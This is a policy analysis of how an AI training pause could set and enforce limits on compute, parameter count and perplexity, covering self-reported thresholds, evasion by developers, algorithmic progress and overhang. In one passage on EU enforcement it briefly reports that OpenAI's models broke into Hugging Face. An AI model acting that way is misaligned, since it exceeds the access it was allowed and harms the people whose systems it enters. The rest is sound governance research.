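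This may be acceptable in a law meant to spare smaller companies, but in a pause it would permit larger runs each year, even as better algorithms made each operation more productive. A pause could instead forbid runs that exceed either the compute limit or the dollar limit, but that would also forbid inefficient runs like the one in the last row, and dropping the cost test is simpler.

Revenue is easier to check than compute cost because it appears in a company's accounts. But a laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and have no revenue because it sells nothing. It could then train the largest model in the world and still avoid the most extensive duties under California and New York law. A pause with a revenue test would also leave it free to continue training.

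### Who supplies the figures

All of these laws rely on developers to calculate for themselves whether they meet the thresholds. Ansari found no independent technical check on these calculations in the EU or the United States. SB 53 does not require developers to report their compute totals.

Executive Order 14110 came closest to an independent check on what developers declared. Officials could have compared those declarations with reports from cluster owners, which would have shown where large runs were possible, and with reports from cloud companies, which would have identified some of the customers. Ansari regards the order as evidence that reporting by cloud companies is feasible, but the order only instructed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring it, so it is weak evidence of how such reports would work in practice.

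The EU has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for supplying false information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office sent additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

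These powers help officials check a declared compute total, but do little to reveal training runs that a provider hasn't declared. Officials can compare a provider's hardware-based estimate with the size of its model and dataset. Testing the model adds little, because a better algorithm can make up for less compute. The guidelines mention no power to enter a data centre, count its chips or read its electricity meter.

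The EU has already had trouble learning of events inside companies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

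California relies on whistleblowers and on the state's attorney general, who can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million. New York's amendments cut its maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also give the state's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, which it could use to require better evidence of compute.

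### Turning a reporting threshold into a ban

Compute estimates need to be more accurate when a threshold triggers a ban than when it triggers a duty to notify. With the Commission's 30 per cent error margin, a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Under the Act, the result is a late notification and perhaps a fine. Under a ban, the same error would mean that a forbidden model had already been trained, and deleting it would not remove what its developers had learned.

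An estimate can also be too high. A provider might expect to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that needs only 8 × 10²⁴. It would then send the Commission an unnecessary notice under the AI Act, or cancel a legal run under a ban. Regulators could keep the 30 per cent margin and still keep runs below 10²⁵ FLOP by approving only those with an estimate below 7.7 × 10²⁴, but this would make the ban stricter than its stated limit.

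The two-week notification deadline would also be too long for a ban. A developer running 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. If it noticed only then that it had reached the threshold, and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, it could have used nearly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time the notice arrived. A ban would have to require approval before a training run starts and measurements while it continues.

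Developers would also have more reason to lie under a ban, because a false figure could let them train a forbidden model, whereas now it only spares them some tests and paperwork. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 1 per cent of the $139 million that 10²⁶ operations cost at $2 per chip-hour, so a developer could treat it as a small extra cost of a forbidden run. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would hurt a large company much more, but only if someone discovered the run. To do that, a verifier would need chip counts, meter readings and access to logs, which these laws do not provide for.

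Under the EU's procedure for contesting the presumption, the provider may keep training while the Commission considers its arguments. A ban could include the same procedure, but the provider would have to wait for the decision before training. The regulator would therefore have to judge from forecasts what the untrained model will be able to do.

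## Limiting the number of parameters

A developer can count its model's parameters exactly, whereas it can only estimate its training compute. Parameters are numbers, most of them stored in large tables. A table with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million parameters, and a large model contains hundreds of tables. The developer chooses the tables' dimensions when it designs the model. Training changes the parameters' values but not how many parameters there are, unless the developer enlarges the model partway through.

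A limit on the number of parameters is attractive for a pause because an inspector could count them from the weight file on the first day of training or years later, without knowing how long the chips ran or how efficiently they worked. But a developer can get a similar result by training a smaller model on more data.

### How far extra data can replace size

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the models' loss, or prediction error:

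loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data.

The published constants were wrong, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and fitted the formula again:

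loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind used its findings to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. A model half that size has a larger second term, 0.1037, so it needs enough data to bring the third term down to 0.0530. The table shows what smaller models would need to match Chinchilla, with compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens:

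| Parameters | Error from size | Error from data must fall to | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 35 billion | 0.1037 | 0.0530 | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 17.5 billion | 0.1320 | 0.0247 | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 billion | 0.1603 | below zero | no amount is enough | none |

Matching Chinchilla with a model half its size takes 2.6 times the tokens and 1.3 times the compute. A developer could easily obtain both, so a limit of 35 billion parameters would do little to prevent it. A limit of 17.5 billion would raise the compute needed to more than five times Chinchilla's. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the error from limited size alone is greater than Chinchilla's errors from size and data combined, so no amount of extra data would be enough to match it.

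These results are extrapolations, because the formula was fitted to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. They also depend heavily on the formula's constants. With DeepMind's original constants, the half-size model would need only 1.8 times as many tokens as Chinchilla and would use 8 per cent less compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports DeepMind's main advice to increase parameters and data at the same rate. But that advice concerns the best balance between the two, and a size limit would push developers away from that balance. *Skaling* (2026), which tests a newer formula, reports that the Chinchilla formula's errors on one collection of models are three to four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

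The formula also leaves out post-training and distillation, both of which can make a small model more useful than its pretraining loss suggests.

Many developers already choose smaller models for commercial reasons. As Besiroglu and colleagues point out, a smaller model trained for longer usually costs less to run once it has customers. A size limit would push developers further towards smaller models, which could work against the purpose of a pause. A 35-billion-parameter model needs about half as much computation per token as Chinchilla, so the same chips could produce about twice as much text with it.

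### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, has two parameter counts. The total includes every parameter in the file, while the active count includes only those used for one token. In Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, the total is more than 30 times the active count:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
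|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | about 5 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 is the largest of the three by total parameters, but Llama has the most active parameters and used the most compute. A pause that limited models to 100 billion parameters would forbid all three if it counted total parameters, but only Llama if it counted active parameters.

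Neither the total number of parameters nor the number active for each token reliably predicts a model's ability. A mixture-of-experts model usually performs better than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than an ordinary model with the same total. The scaling formula doesn't show which count to use, because DeepMind fitted it to models that use all their parameters for every token.

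A pause should probably count total parameters. A developer under a limit on active parameters could keep adding sub-networks without exceeding it. A developer can also change the active count without adding any parameters, by adjusting the setting for how many sub-networks each token passes through. The drawback of counting the total is that it would forbid some models that took relatively little compute to train.

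Even a limit on total parameters has to define which parameters count. Language models contain a table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and some researchers leave it out of the count. With 150,000 tokens and 1,000 numbers for each, this table has 150 million parameters, a quarter of a 600-million-parameter model. In a 70-billion-parameter model with the same number of tokens and 10,000 numbers for each, it makes up about 2 per cent. Counting every stored parameter would avoid the dispute.

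A developer can also use the same parameters more than once. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the example of image models that apply the same parameters to different parts of a picture. A language model can similarly pass each token through the same layers several times. This adds computation, and possibly ability, without adding parameters.

### Several models run together

If the limit were 100 billion parameters, a developer could train ten specialized models with 90 billion each and use a small program to send each question to the most suitable one. Every model would comply, but the product would draw on 900 billion parameters, much like a single mixture-of-experts model that the limit would forbid.

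Counting the parameters of all the models in a product together would close this gap, but it would also catch harmless combinations. A chatbot might use one model to answer questions, another to filter out dangerous requests and a third to turn text into speech. Adding a safety filter could put the product over the limit. Products also change often, and a customer can connect models from different companies without telling those companies.

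A narrower rule would add up the parameters of models that a developer trained together or designed to share a task, and exempt filters that can only block an output. It would count identical copies once, since they contain no more learned information than a single copy. Someone would still have to judge what counts as the same task. If the developer merged its ten specialist models into one, that model would have only 90 billion parameters and would comply, even though it combined the training of all ten.

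### Size in laws and pause proposals

Under recital 98 of the EU AI Act, models should count as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and have learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. Recitals are introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its data, such as the next word in a text. The number of parameters is also the first of seven criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The list, which sets no limit on size, also includes the training data, compute, test results and number of users.

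When the European Commission turned the recital into a practical test, it replaced the billion-parameter threshold with 10²³ FLOP of training compute and a condition on what the model can generate. It preferred compute because it reflects both model size and the amount of data in a single number. Its guidelines list eight models with roughly a billion parameters. The largest, with 3.8 billion, used the least compute, while a model with 1 billion used almost nine times as much.

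*Bill S.31*, a 2023 bill in the Massachusetts Legislature, defined a large-scale generative model by size alone, as one with at least a billion parameters. Companies operating such models would have had to register with the state's attorney general and assess risks regularly, but the bill did not set a maximum size. Legislators later took the bill up in a new draft, according to BillTrack50.

No pause proposal seems to use the number of parameters as its only limit. The closest is the proposal from PauseAI (2024), a group that campaigns for a global pause. The proposal would forbid training a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP for training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* explains that the group does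 not rely on size alone because better algorithms could make smaller models dangerous.

PauseAI doesn't specify which parameters to count. If it means the total, Kimi K2 exceeds the size limit by 4 per cent, although its training used less than a third of the compute limit. Moonshot could probably have complied by making the model slightly smaller, with little effect on its abilities. Llama 3.1 405B is well under the size limit but used almost four times the compute limit.

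PauseAI also wants to require an international agency's approval for new training runs of models above a certain size, and suggests a threshold of one billion parameters. This is low enough to cover models that run on a phone. The agency would have to review many harmless projects unless it also exempted runs that use little compute.

Other proposals focus on measures other than parameter count, even when they mention size. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the 2023 letter as a call to pause training of models "larger than GPT-4", but suggests a training compute threshold for judging whether a model is more powerful. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also bases its moratorium on computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom is from PauseAI, consider compute, chip speed, memory measurements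 and capability tests as triggers for a pause, but not parameter count.

### Checking a model's size

A verifier with access to the weight file can count the parameters by multiplying the dimensions of each table and adding up the results. The count cannot be determined from the file size alone, because the size also depends on the number format. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers and 35 gigabytes with 4-bit numbers.

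An inspector could count the parameters without receiving the weights, by running a small program on the developer's own computers that reports only the total. Developers may object even to this, since they treat a model's size as a trade secret. The inspector also has to confirm that the weights file belongs to the model being trained on the chips, because a developer could present a small model while training a larger one. Repeating a few recorded training steps from the file would expose the substitution.

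The EU already has a way to collect parameter counts. Companies that sign its *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to document each model they put on the market and to give the AI Office the details on request. The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* calls for the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures. National authorities and companies that build on the model receive only a range, and the highest range is anything above a trillion.

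The form has no entry for active parameters, but it includes the compute used in a sample inference task. Suppose a model uses 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. At two operations per parameter, that implies about 32 billion active parameters. However, the developer supplies all these figures and must have them ready only when the model goes on the market, while a pause would require them before training starts.

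A verifier without access to the file can use the cluster's memory to calculate an upper limit on the number of parameters. Conventional training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. A cluster of 16 H100s can therefore train a model with about 80 billion parameters, or a larger one if the developer keeps some of the numbers in ordinary computer memory. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the same calculation gives a limit of 50 trillion parameters, which is too high to be useful.

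Network traffic between chips is another clue to the number of parameters. In a common training method, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and exchange an update for every parameter after each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of updates in 16-bit numbers is 140 gigabytes. But developers can compress the updates or divide the model among the chips in other ways, so a verifier who doesn't know the method could misjudge the number badly.

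A size limit doesn't make hidden models easier to find. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

### Adding a size limit to a compute limit

A size limit would be most useful as a second limit, because an inspector can apply it to a finished model whose training records are missing or false. It would also make cheating on the compute limit less rewarding. Suppose a pause allowed no more than 10 billion parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the scaling formula, a developer that secretly exceeded the compute limit but kept to the size limit still couldn't match Chinchilla's loss, however long it trained. If the pause limited only compute, the developer could put the extra compute into a larger model.

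Parameter count can also help a regulator interpret compute figures. One model on the Commission's list has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The smaller model used about 70 per cent more compute. If both had learned from the same kind of text, the formula would give the smaller one a loss of 2.27 and the larger one 2.10, where lower is better. A regulator that looked only at compute would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

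Only a low limit would have these effects, and it would require most developers to redesign their models. The rule would also have to either exempt existing models above the limit or ban further training of them. A high limit, such as PauseAI's 10¹² parameters, would mainly restrict very large mixture-of-experts models. Developers could then train smaller models for longer, until they reached the compute limit.

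## How better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit

A compute limit fixes the number of operations a developer may use, but the same number of operations produces a better model each year, because researchers keep improving training methods, model designs and data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

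effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

It is convenient to set efficiency at 1 on the pause's baseline date. If efficiency then triples each year, it reaches 9 after two years. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP on the baseline date would then need 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that obeys a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the baseline date.

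*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms combined. A cap on training compute stops hardware and spending from making runs larger, but it doesn't limit the growth from algorithms.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from models whose size, data and performance they know. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7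 a year, which most writers round to 3.

Ho has since become less confident in such figures. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he explains that his statistical approach assumed every lab had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval around the 2024 estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

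Another method is to pick a level of ability and track the least training compute anyone has used to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this with Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from a combined index of tests. Its main result is that the compute needed halves every two months. But each trend line rests on a few models, and one unusual pair can distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

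These estimates may also credit algorithms with gains from elsewhere. If researchers count only the compute of a small model that learned from a large one, distillation looks like a big improvement in efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three published estimates with halving times of six to eight months and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. According to the article, the two estimates about training are misleading, and the third, about the cost of running models, mostly reflects distillation.

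Experiments avoid some of these problems. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, reports an experiment that trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the oldest data to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Measured together, the improvements were equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.57 each year. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the experiment left out synthetic data and post-training.

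Ho's own best guess, with post-training included, is 10 times a year, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The choice of estimate matters a great deal for a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves runs below 10²² unmonitored. The table shows how long it would take for a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP on the baseline date to need only 10²²:

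| Gain in efficiency per year | Source of the estimate | Time for the compute needed to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Dwarkesh Podcast | 10 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2 years |
| 60× | MIRI | 13 months |

### Gains that depend on scale

Every row in the table assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern components from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the improvements it tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements it had not tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

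They explain most of the difference by two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older language model design, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size and data, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction was a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year.

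The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures extrapolate across at least four orders of magnitude. If the finding holds, though, efficiency depends on the size of the training run, so a compute cap also limits how much developers gain from new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Under a fixed cap, progress would eventually stop, however many improvements researchers found.

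The caps in current proposals are too high to undo the gains already made from better algorithms. Even a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 77 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, so developers would keep the full benefit of the Transformer. They would lose only the benefit of future ideas that need training runs above the cap.

The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on which method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts models, trained with ever more compute, seem to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate in that comparison is zero. A pause that adjusts its compute limit for efficiency therefore has to specify the reference method, preferably the best one in use on the baseline date.

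### Whether AI has raised the rate

Most of these estimates describe years when people did nearly all the research. The best evidence of a change is METR's review of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. If the doubling applied to algorithmic efficiency, a gain of 3 times a year would become 9 times, because each year would bring two years of progress. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need 1.2 × 10²⁴.

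The evidence for the headline figure is weaker than it appears. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

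Others dispute what caused the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it also buys more chips for their experiments. Counting those chips separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale training in reasoning may have caused the jump. OpenAI's models show a similar doubling in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to help much, and Anthropic's came about a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, each company may get the speed-up only once.

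Other signs also suggest that AI is helping to improve algorithms. A July 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding tasks on about 8 per cent of working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. In the same month, METR (2026) said it was credible that AI had begun to accelerate algorithmic progress, but hard to tell by how much. A drafter who assumed a threefold gain each year would probably underestimate the current rate.

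### Whether progress would continue during a pause

A pause would stop the large training runs that researchers now use to test their ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some ideas also work only on large models. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would struggle both to find the best ideas and to benefit from them.

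*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also predicts slower progress at the frontier if developers have to rely on better methods alone. In its data, training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. During a pause, the less efficient ones could improve a great deal without large training runs by learning what their rivals already know.

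Researchers could also keep working on data. The gains in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment appeared at a very small scale, and many came from better filtering of web pages, which researchers can test on small models. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably more because of better data than scale. Post-training offers further gains, since a little compute there can add a lot of ability.

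AI systems can already run small experiments well. *TasteVal* (2026) compared them with human experts on research tasks with a budget of 40 GPU-hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times as high as the experts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37) on the paper's measure of efficiency in using experimental compute. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, 40 GPU-hours is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below any proposed limit.

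A pause on large runs would also free chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If OpenAI had moved that share to experiments, its experimental compute would have risen by 10.6 per cent and, under Tadepalli's formula, its software progress by about 5 per cent. However, the formula counts a thousand small experiments as equal to one large one, and the two sides disagree about whether they are.

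How quickly better algorithms weaken a compute cap probably depends on where the cap is set. Under a cap at the level of today's largest runs, developers could improve only by finding methods that nobody has yet, and being unable to do larger runs would set them back. Under a cap far below the frontier, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, they would be catching up with existing models, which show that the result is possible and whose outputs they could train on. Estimates of algorithmic progress are highest for this kind of catching up, so a low cap is likely to weaken sooner than a high one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

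### Lowering the limit over time

The simplest correction is a limit that falls on a published schedule. If a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP falls to a third each year, it reaches 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Developers can plan around the dates, and the verifier's calculations stay the same, apart from a rule for runs that are under way when the limit drops. The weakness is that the treaty's authors have to guess the rate in advance:

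| Actual gain in efficiency per year | Effective compute allowed after three years, fixed cap (FLOP) | The same, cap falling to a third each year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.57 a year, the schedule makes the pause seven times stricter than intended. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the pause becomes 37 times looser than intended, though that is still much better than a fixed cap.

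A technical body could revise the limit as evidence arrives. Scher and colleagues would allow changes after their agreement takes effect, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel. Such a body can respond to breakthroughs that a preset schedule did not allow for, but it has to act quickly. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold each year, the limit would become ten times too loose before each annual review, or 1.8 times too loose before each quarterly one. Developers could not be sure of the limit beyond the next review, and they would lobby over it. The verifier would have to supply the evidence by testing models from approved runs and comparing their scores with the compute used. Developers would have a reason to play down their own improvements, since good results would lower everyone's limit.

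A third option would use a formula to tie the limit to measured capability. The treaty could name a reference model and set the cap at, say, half the smallest amount of compute any later model has used to match its test scores. If somebody matched it with 4 × 10²³ FLOP, the cap would fall to 2 × 10²³ without a vote. This follows actual progress more closely than a schedule and leaves less to judgement than a panel does. It is also the least predictable option for developers, because a rival's success can outlaw a run they have already planned. A pair of models like GPT-5 and Grok 4 would cut the cap to a fifth of its previous level in a month. The verifier would need accurate compute totals and tests that developers cannot train for, and would have to replace the tests once most models got nearly full marks. A measure of how well models predict text could replace the test scores, but it has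 its own problems.

Lowering the cap on a set schedule, with a body that can speed it up, would combine some of the strengths of both approaches. Developers would know the highest limit they could expect in any year, and the cap would still fall if the body did nothing.

### The enforcement breaking point

Lowering the training compute limit keeps dangerous models illegal, but it also reduces the number of chips needed to break the rule. MIRI's draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and a cluster of that size would take two years to complete an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Once the training limit has fallen to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, the same cluster could reach it in 27 days. To restore the two years, the treaty would have to reduce the permitted cluster to 0.6 of an H100.

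In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten introduced the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level to which the compute needed for a violation must fall before a policy stops working. They compare monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding undeclared facilities, and conclude that the last becomes impractical first.

Monitoring still works under a lower limit because inspectors deal with each known chip individually, so the change makes monitoring more expensive but does not alter the method. Tracking new chips also still works, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and only one, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Searching for undeclared sites gets harder, because inspectors have no list of places to inspect, and small sites look like ordinary buildings and far outnumber large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to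 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Satellite detection is estimated to fail for sites below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents (enough chips of any kind to match 10,000 H100s). This estimate rests on a single open study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberately hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could still escape notice.

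A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which is too little to train a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP with the algorithms available on the baseline date. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the site could train an equivalent model in a year-long run after about 23 months of progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it could do so after about 11 months. Satellite monitoring alone would then no longer be enough to enforce a ban on such models, even if the treaty lowered its compute cap on schedule.

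A pause can delay the weakening of its compute limit by finding and registering chips early. If it tracks all new chips from the start, the only unregistered chips can be ones sold before it began, and their number can't grow. Better algorithms are harder to contain. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

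### Overhang

Overhang is the stock of unused chips, algorithms and data that builds up during a pause and allows a jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Critics of pauses argue that gradual progress is safer because people find the faults in each generation of models before the next arrives. After a pause, several generations' worth of progress might come at once.

Suppose a two-year pause caps runs at the size of the largest existing one. The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If the supply of chips keeps up that pace and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers could use 4.1² × 3² ≈ 151 times as much effective compute when the pause ends as when it began. Under a fixed cap, they would have used the ninefold gain from algorithms during the pause, leaving an overhang,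 or possible jump when the cap is lifted, of about 17 times. Lowering the cap to hold effective compute constant would keep the pause effective but increase the overhang to the full 151 times.

Defenders of a pause can reply that without it, developers would have reached the same 151-fold increase by the same date. The pause makes the increase more abrupt when it ends, but it also gives the world two years with weaker models and time to prepare. The increase would probably also be smaller than 151-fold, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for large runs. They would also lose practice in running very large clusters, and a frontier run takes months even when the chips are ready.

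Chip production matters most for the hardware part of the overhang. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey records that Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues both include caps on it. If the number of chips stayed constant, the jump in the example would fall from 151 times to 9 times. The algorithmic part would remain, because researchers would still know what they had learned. If some algorithmic ideas work only at large scale, nobody could measure their value during the pause, and developers would discover it all at once in the first large runs afterwards.

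Regulators can spread out the jump by raising the cap in steps. If the limit on effective compute triples every quarter, developers need five steps to use a 151-fold overhang, and regulators can test the new models after each step. This works only if the pause ends as planned. If it collapses because a government withdraws or a company defects, nobody enforces the steps, and developers can use the spare chips immediately. The risk from overhang therefore depends on both its size and the chance that the pause lasts until its end condition is met.

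## Limiting how well a model predicts text

A pause can also limit how well a model predicts text after pretraining, instead of the compute used in pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

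Under his proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Developers would still have to settle the level of the limits, the other measurements and the milestone. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits on AI capability, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

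### Calculating loss and perplexity

At each point in a test text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that really did come next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the test text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. The loss is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity".

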